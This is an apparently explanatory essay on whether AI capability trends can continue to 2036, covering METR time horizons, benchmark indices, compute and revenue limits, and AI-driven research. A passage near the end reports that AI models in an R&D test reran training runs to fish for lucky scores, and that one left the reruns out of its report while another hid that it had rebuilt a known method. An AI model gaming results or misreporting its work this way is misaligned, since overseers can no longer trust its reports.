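METR's method treats the times humans take to complete tasks as exact, although many of them come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

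The horizons themselves were much less certain, and their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent. If the engineers METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers, by as much as individual engineers differ from one another, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR also bases its task times only on successful human attempts. If half the people who try a task fail, it is harder than the successful times suggest. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

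These errors do not change the slope. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the whole line moves up or down on a logarithmic axis without tilting. Such errors have little effect on a ten-year forecast. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months of progress, depending on the doubling time. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would matter more, because it would shift a milestone ten years away by a year.

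An error that grows with task length could change the slope of the trend line, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have used stronger engineers for its harder tasks. If so, its times for long tasks are shorter than an average engineer would need, its estimates of recent models' horizons are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

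In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had made the trend look slightly too steep. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, and early models' by less. At the current pace, 20 percent is about five weeks of progress.

The measured slope is fairly reliable for the tasks in the set, but reanalyzing METR's data can't establish whether those tasks represent anything else.

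### Stitching benchmarks together

A time horizon depends on one organisation's software tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on dozens of benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and common sense. These benchmarks are hard to combine because hardly any of them is useful across many generations of models. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so their scores wouldn't show which is better. A test easy enough to show the difference would be useless for comparing today's good models, which would all get nearly full marks.

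Ho and colleagues solved this by linking benchmarks through the models that were tested on more than one of them. If model A outscored model B on an old test, and model C outscored A on a newer one, all three can be placed on the same scale, even if B and C were never tested on the same benchmark. In their equation, score = σ(α(C − D)), each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, there are 255 unknown values. A computer adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the 1,324 real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

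Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, since adding 10 to every C and every D doesn't change the fit. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index, where GPT-5 scores 150.

The fitting uses no dates or information about computing power, yet the best models' scores rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval: 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Under the previous section's conversion formula, this rate means that horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. The ends of the interval correspond to doubling times of about five months and a little over three months.

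This agreement with METR's pace is mostly circular, because Ho and colleagues got their conversion formula by fitting a line between their scores and METR's horizons. Any index that rose steadily over the same period would produce a rate close to METR's when converted that way. The scores do provide independent evidence of steady improvement, with no sign of a plateau up to late 2025, because they come from a large collection of tests that METR was not involved in.

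A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models scored higher than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers describe the scores better than one. The first is close to general capability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it reflects being strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and leave out most of the work people are paid for.

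### Did progress speed up?

Ho and colleagues tested their trend with a hindcast, which means they made a forecast using only old data and compared it with what happened. A straight line fitted to scores up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Every model that set a new record after September 2024 was a reasoning model. They then used a computer search to find the date when the slope changed most, which was April 2024. Capability grew by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast.

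Ho and colleagues set a threshold of 2 for calling something an acceleration, so this one just missed. They also tested the detector on artificial data. It detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the cases where the pace never changed, so a detection justifies little more than a closer look.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date.

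Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, because a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, a straight line had clearly larger errors than curves that steepened over time. The best description used one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

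WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fit its results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. There may also have been too little data to tell, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers targeted these fields, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks. The one measure whose conditions differed from those of recent training showed no acceleration. This fits the warning, but a single measure is weak evidence.

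The result also complicates extrapolation. The best-fitting curve has a break that coincides with the invention of reasoning models. Nobody could have included that break in early 2024, because OpenAI had not yet released the first such model.

A second acceleration may already be under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz explains that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling comes on top of the faster pace that reasoning models brought. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

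Public data allow a rough check. If the pace of progress on the ECI had doubled and the conversion to horizons still held, the horizon doubling time should have fallen from about four months to about two. METR's figure for public models is 3.6 months, a much smaller speed-up than in the assessment. Both findings could be right, because the assessment covers a single company and METR's figure may average over a longer period.

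### The argument over the S-curve

Every exponential trend in the real world eventually ends. An epidemic grows exponentially until it runs short of people to infect, and then it levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve called a *sigmoid*. The early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down at the *inflection point*, where the curve has reached half its final height.

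Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's graph might already be past the middle. The three work at the University of Pennsylvania and published their paper in February 2026. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it turns. METR had said that a sigmoid would put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025.

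They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" ability is what a language model can do without reasoning, and "reasoning" ability applies only to reasoning models. Each follows its own sigmoid. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then took over in time to keep total ability rising. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

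Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, in which capability is the product of k sigmoids spaced evenly in time. Before the first sigmoid reaches its inflection point, the product grows like e^(kx). The growth rate drops each time a sigmoid flattens, and the product levels off after the last inflection point. A string of breakthroughs can therefore look like one long exponential until the breakthroughs stop. This is a plausible account of how technologies develop, but in the simplified version the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. The fitted version allows a temporary speed-up while reasoning is being introduced.

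As evidence for the plateau, Ge and colleagues report how far each curve was from METR's time horizons. The square root of each figure is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid comes out clearly ahead, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid to minimize its error in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons. Only the last few models matter when error is measured in minutes. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, so any sensible curve will be close to it in minutes, while a 20 percent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is half an hour.

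The bottom row shows that the table is weak evidence for choosing between the curves. A product of two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a special case, since γ₂ can be almost zero. If Ge and colleagues had fitted both curves to the same target, the more flexible one could not have done three times worse. All the misses are also *in-sample*: they measure how well a curve matches the data used to draw it. With only 15 points, a close match is little evidence that the curve would predict a sixteenth.

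Ge and colleagues' list ends on 19 November 2025, with fifteen data points. A sixteenth was already available from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later that month and had a horizon of almost five hours. Their sigmoid reached half its final height in June 2025, when it had to be below about 2 hours 42 minutes, the longest horizon in their data. Its ceiling therefore can't have been much above six hours and was probably well below that, which left little room for Opus 4.5. METR then estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Because METR had changed its task set in the meantime and the estimate's wide interval extended down to 5.3 hours, it is still barely possible to fit that model under the curve, but it would be hard to fit a horizon of 27 hours.

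In May 2026, Scott Alexander made fun of the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. He gave it first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and showed that the next model released was far above the predicted curve. He accepts that the trend will flatten one day. The world airspeed record, for example, rose through several generations of engine, each with its own limit, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody wanted to pay for the next one. But he complains that people keep assuming a trend is flattening just as they look at it. Without a good model of what causes a trend, he would assume it will continue for about as long as it already has.

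In the base-and-reasoning model's forecast, the horizon instead stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Both that forecast and the exponential turned out to be too low. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon should have grown from Opus 4.5's five hours to about six and a half by the time Opus 4.6 appeared, but METR measured 12. The forecast also assumed that reasoning would reach half its final strength in June 2026, so further improvements in it could at most have doubled the horizon from there. METR's November figures show no levelling off.

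Later data have therefore ruled out one curve and made the other look like a poor fit, but they have not weakened the underlying idea that progress depends on a supply of breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the January 2026 data, supports their point about fragility. It found four reasonable curves that described the past about equally well and predicted held-out results almost equally well, but disagreed strongly about the future.

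### Eight years of data and a ten-year forecast

METR's record begins with GPT-2 in February 2019, so it covers less than eight years. A forecast for late 2036 has to cover a longer period than that.

The next decade could match the last in doublings even if progress slowed to less than half its present pace. Fifteen and a half more doublings in ten years would average 7.7 months each, more than twice as long as a doubling takes now. Progress could also continue at its present pace until the middle of 2031 and then stop completely, and the total would be the same. Anyone who expects fewer doublings than in the last decade must therefore expect a slowdown that is either severe or early.

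A severe slowdown is possible. The one clear change of pace in the record came from a new training method and happened within a few months. Since eight years contained one such break, ten more could easily contain another, and the graph doesn't show whether it would speed progress up or slow it down.

Time horizons may also stop being a useful measure before the trend ends. Cotra doubts that they mean much beyond a few weeks of work. Five people can't debug one program in a fifth of the time it takes one person, because debugging is a single train of thought. But a project that would take one person a year is usually made up of shorter jobs that a manager can divide among a team. If that is true of most long projects, a model that could reliably do two weeks' work might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others. Its horizon would then jump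 from weeks to years without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a project also need to understand it as a whole, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for a team without that understanding might itself take two months.

There is no comparable record for work that nobody can check automatically. METR has only two grades, a year apart, for the design of evaluations. Nobody has measured a doubling time for a lawyer's advice or a head teacher's decisions, and the software trend can't supply one, because the method that sped up programming depends on quick, reliable checking. If models carry over what they learn from checkable tasks, the software trend could be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. Otherwise, systems in 2036 could do years of programming unaided but still need a person to decide which programs are worth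 writing.

Trend lines also leave out the causes of progress. Ho and colleagues extended theirs by three years, to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, a gain three times as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They called the forecast naive because slower growth in computing power could slow progress, while AI's help with research could speed it up.

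## Whether the inputs to AI progress can keep growing for ten years

Since 2020, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold each year, and this growth produced much of the steady rise in test scores. A forecast of steady progress to 2036 is therefore also a forecast about money, chips, electricity and research, which a forecaster can check separately from the scores.

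### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

A *scaling law* describes how a model's performance changes with the amount of computing power that goes into training it. The name is a little grand for what is only a regularity in the data. A common form is

L = E + aC^(−b),

where L is the model's error when it predicts text, C is training compute, and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove. Researchers estimate a and b from experiments, and b is small. If b is 0.05, close to the value OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, ten times as much compute removes about 11 percent of the removable error. Removing 11 percent of what remains takes ten times as much again.

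Benchmark scores have followed a similar pattern, rising by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. In symbols, P = k log₁₀ C, where P is performance, C is compute, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. For P to rise by the same amount every year, developers have to multiply C by the same factor every year.

Suppose developers only add the same amount of compute each year. If today's largest training run uses 1 unit of compute, then at fivefold annual growth last year's used 0.2 units, and the increase was 0.8. If developers add another 0.8 units each year, the largest run in 2036 will use 9 units, compared with 9.8 million if fivefold growth continues. The base-10 logarithms of those numbers are 0.95 and 7. If progress is proportional to the logarithm of compute, adding a constant amount each year would produce about a seventh as much progress as continued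 fivefold growth.

Even linear progress requires exponential growth in compute if methods stay fixed. Better methods can make up for slower growth in compute, but they must then keep improving by a constant factor.

### What has been multiplying

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Most of the growth has come from spending more, because performance per dollar has risen by only 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a fivefold increase in compute requires spending to rise about 3.4-fold (5 divided by 1.49), which is close to the 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports.

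Developers have also made *algorithmic progress*, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in March 2025 that a given amount of compute goes about three times further each year. He multiplied this by fourfold annual growth in compute to get twelvefold annual growth in *effective compute*. Using Epoch AI's current figure of fivefold growth in compute gives fifteenfold. Todd also estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 in three months could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 about 300,000 times over.

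The threefold figure is very uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, argues for a far higher number, and a commenter on the post calculates that its data imply a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost each year for some levels of capability. These estimates measure how quickly the cost of matching existing capabilities falls. Progress beyond the best existing models may be slower. According to Epoch AI, the price of *using* a model of a given quality has also fallen, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the quality.

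It's also doubtful that compute and algorithms can be separated this neatly. Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that researchers need large experiments to discover most important software innovations, and that many of them help only large models. If that is right, algorithmic progress would slow along with growth in compute, so a forecaster can't assume that one will make up for the other.

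The newest input is the training that produces reasoning models and agents. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Spending on this training started very low. Todd estimated that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's r1 cost only about $1 million, when leading companies could afford $1 billion. Developers could therefore scale it up a thousandfold without waiting for more chips to be built.

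If reinforcement learning grows from 1 percent of a training budget to 50 percent, spending on it grows fiftyfold on top of any growth in the budget, but after that its share can at most double. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted on these grounds that the horizon's growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year towards its earlier pace of about threefold. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by then, though the prediction also covers 2027.

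Models can also spend more compute on thinking before they answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose by the same amount each time its thinking time grew by the same factor, so steady gains here also require exponential growth in thinking time.

### Ten more years at the present rates

The table extends four of Epoch AI's growth rates for ten years.

| Input | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
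|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold | 9.8 million-fold |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5-fold | 276,000-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9,500-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 54-fold |

Suppose a top training run costs $1 billion in 2026. This is probably too low, since GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, and growth of 3.5-fold a year would turn that into $1 billion in less than three years. Even from this low starting point, the same growth would raise the cost of a single run to $1 trillion by the middle of 2032 and $276 trillion by late 2036, more than twice what the world now produces in a year.

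The number of chips required is just as far out of reach. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Ten years of fivefold annual growth would bring that to 5 × 10³³. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40 percent of that. Finishing the larger run in 100 days would take about 1.4 trillion H100s. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

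At today's efficiency, those chips would draw about 1,500 terawatts. OpenAI's figures for its data centres imply that computing power per watt has been growing by about a third each year. If that continued for ten years, the run would need almost 90 terawatts, about 25 times as much electricity as the world generates.

Compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year until 2036 unless the economy grows on an unprecedented scale. Anyone who claims that AI progress will stay steady has to explain what will replace that growth in compute.

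### When each input runs short

Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold. This is possible because the leading companies still use a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers had less than half. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems and image generation.

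In the essay's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total supply. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even after allowing for better chips. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, by 2034 it would exceed the world economy's present annual output.

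Later figures from individual companies support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power and related infrastructure was just under $10 billion for July to September 2026 and is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic alone would be spending $1 trillion a year by about the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) expected capital spending by the large cloud companies, which build most of the data centres, to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of 2026. They can borrow to keep investing, but lenders will want to see revenue.

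Todd's estimates for chips and electricity are older and rougher. In early 2025, Todd thought that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, mainly by moving capacity from phones, but that making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. Dividing the growth in computing power sold by the gain in performance per dollar suggests that the number of chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. If that's right, the fivefold margin will last until about early 2028. Todd also calculated that if chip sales stayed at their 2025 level, AI would use more than 4 percent of American electricity by 2028. A further tenfold increase would take it past 40 percent and require an enormous number of new power stations.

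Data centres also take time to build. One that draws a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, takes roughly two years, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the power of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be about 2.5 times as much after fourteen months, whereas fivefold yearly growth would require six or seven times as much. Developers can train one model across several sites or train it for longer, but neither method will keep making up a shortfall that large for many years.

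Data looks like less of a constraint. According to analysis Todd cited, enough text and other material exists for the training runs expected by 2028. Developers can also use reasoning models to generate training data, for example by asking a model to solve 100,000 mathematics problems and training the next model on the correct solutions. This works only where a computer can check the answer.

None of these limits would stop progress suddenly. Epoch AI stresses in its essay on compute shares that flat spending would still add chips every year, and that each year's chips would be better. Hardware's capacity for useful work can also grow faster than its raw computing power. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

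### Todd's race

Todd combined these limits into an argument about the years 2028 to 2032. A training run with 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-4 used, the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, could happen by around 2028. It would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford. The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to the Apollo programme, and later ones trillions.

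Research also gets harder as people find the easy improvements, so a constant rate of algorithmic progress needs an exponentially growing research workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. The supply of talented people can't support that growth for long.

In Todd's view, therefore, progress will continue or accelerate if AI earns enough to pay for the next round of training before that round becomes unaffordable, and takes over enough research before companies run out of researchers. Otherwise, progress will slow. Todd thought the two outcomes about equally likely, though the estimate for continued or faster progress varied between 30 and 80 percent "depending on the day".

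Todd illustrated the slowdown by supposing that compute and algorithmic efficiency grow by 50 percent a year instead of tripling. A leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take more than 14 years instead of 2.5. That figure is too pessimistic if each grows by 50 percent, because effective compute would then grow 2.25-fold a year and the leap would take about seven years. Fourteen years is roughly right if their combined growth is 50 percent a year.

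Even in the milder version, the next decade would fall short of the last. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year until the end of 2030 and 2.25-fold a year for the next six years, the total gain on a logarithmic scale would be about 60 percent of what ten years of twelvefold growth would produce. Measured by METR's time horizons, the shortfall would be smaller or absent, because the horizons are now doubling much faster than they did on average over the last decade. A new training method as productive as reasoning could also close the gap, and Todd expected at least one more in the following four years.

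Todd thinks a decade of steady progress is unlikely. On his account, either AI begins to pay for and carry out its own development, or the supply of inputs falls behind. By late 2026 there was some evidence about both possibilities.

### Whether AI can pay for itself

Erdil's case for a slower future is based on AI revenue, which measures what people will pay for AI and avoids arguments about benchmarks. American jobs that people can do from home pay a total of about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil scaled that up to the world, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs in poorer countries, and arrived at roughly $20 trillion. AI that could do all remote work might be expected to earn about that much, so Erdil uses the figure as a target.

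Erdil used Nvidia's revenue as the measure because the company publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to the whole industry. Continued exponential growth would bring that revenue to $20 trillion seven or eight years after 2025. But since early 2023, annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles.

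If the first doubling takes one year, the next takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4 years, and the three after that take 2, 2.9 and 4.2 years. Revenue then grows about 25-fold in ten years, compared with roughly a thousandfold if it doubled every year. Erdil didn't insist on the 30 percent figure, because almost any slowdown leads to a forecast of several decades.

The precedent was the dotcom boom of the 1990s, when internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil's median forecast was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, with a 30 percent chance that it would take ten years or less.

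So far, revenue growth has sped up, though Erdil expected it to slow. An essay on Todd's blog, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. If the growth rate had fallen by 30 percent with each doubling after 2024, revenue would have grown about 1.9-fold in 2025 and 1.6-fold in 2026.

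Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total revenue would grow faster as Anthropic's share rises even if neither company's growth rate increased. But Anthropic's growth also sped up. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI.

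Erdil also calculated that AI brought in only about $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of computing power, roughly equal to world output per person, and saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase. But Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first months of 2026, while its quarterly spending on compute reportedly only doubled, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Unless the reports are badly wrong, revenue per chip has risen a good deal.

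The measure Erdil used gives a more mixed picture. Growth in Nvidia's AI sales settled at about 70 percent a year after 2023, so sales did not follow the straight line that Erdil saw, but their growth did not accelerate either. The computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. AI developers' sales have sped up much more than their suppliers' sales.

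Two years of strong revenue growth don't refute a forecast about the next twenty. A 1995 prediction that internet revenue growth would slow would have looked just as mistaken in 1998. Growth at the 2026 rate also has to end soon, since eightfold yearly growth from $45 billion would pass Erdil's $20 trillion in less than three years. But the money shortage in Todd's argument would come in the next few years, and the revenue figures make it less likely.

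### Whether AI can do the research

The evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks until 29 October 2026. They examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

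The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the drop. The older scores may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

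The speed-up is hard to see from outside Anthropic because the case for it depends on models the company has not released. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at the Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. This claim matters most for the next ten years, but readers have little means of checking it. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions freely, but the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public therefore can't see what METR examined when it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

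METR had some independence. It accepts no payment from AI companies, although it uses their models for free. It disclosed that one team member had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had concluded otherwise.

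In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster algorithms must be improving if the overall pace of progress has doubled. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally to progress, and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Cotra took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

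Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine as

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour × experiment compute)^(1/2).

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, tripling the rate of progress requires nine (3²) times as much effective labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the present figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Ten times as much effective labour means the equivalent of giving each researcher ten days of work time per calendar day, not hiring ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

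A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with what models can do alone. If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, the whole job gets ten times faster. In practice AI takes some time too, so a tenfold speed-up would leave people with less than a tenth of their former work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Writing code is also only part of research.

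Owen and Bye (2026) tested the whole research process in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong existing method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That method had been published recently, and neither model had seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

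Sol made a small improvement, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Epoch AI credited it with 15 percent of the human method's gain, down from 35 percent before adjusting for the fact that Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol omitted them from its report. A person would have to check everything the models submitted, which would reduce the time they save.

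Newer models had probably read about the human method during training, so they had less to invent. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding that method, without saying so, but still fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Carrying out a good idea seems difficult for these models even when they don't have to come up with it.

This is one task, and Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. The result is also more consistent with METR's assessment than it first appears. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs of it. Models can speed up the people who choose the ideas and check the work, even if they can't replace them. Cotra's tenfold figure, which leaves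 very little for those people to do, is doubtful. If research labour has sped up less than tenfold, either the doubling has other causes or one of Cotra's simplifying assumptions is wrong.

Replacing people wouldn't remove every limit either. Most models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't hold for every doubling. He gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers work on it, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before they can work out the next.

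AI research has the same problem. A training run is a long sequence of calculations, and each can start only when the one before it has finished. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. A million copies of a model could exchange results more easily than a million people could, but they would all overlook the same things.

Trammell calls the tools for dividing and recombining work *parallelisation technology*. If it improves as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, the usual prediction of explosive progress still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, explosive progress comes later. If it improves more slowly still, automation might raise the growth rate only once. Nobody knows which of these is right, because hardly anyone has measured how fast parallelisation technology improves. Trammell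 suggests giving ever larger teams of agents the same research problem and recording when extra agents stop helping.

Erdil expects a shortage of compute and data for experiments to stop any runaway growth in software alone, and gives about a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold within a decade while the stock of compute barely grows. Erdil concedes that the arguments on this point "are not very strong".

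### Steady progress by another route

Faster research could roughly offset a slowdown in compute growth. Effective compute now grows about fifteenfold a year, because compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. If spending on training stopped growing around 2030, compute would rise only with chip performance per dollar, by about 1.5-fold a year. Algorithms would then have to become ten times as efficient every year to maintain the current growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 2.1 times the current rate of algorithmic progress, a speed-up within the range that Cotra infers for Anthropic today.

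However, Anthropic reached that pace while its compute was growing fast. Under Cotra's formula, getting the same result with fewer new chips for experiments requires much more research labour. Even that extra labour might not be enough if Erdil is right that the best methods appear only at larger scales. The pace would also have to hold from 2030 to 2036. Improving tenfold each year for those six years would make algorithms a million times as efficient, and nobody knows whether there is that much improvement left to find.

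## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

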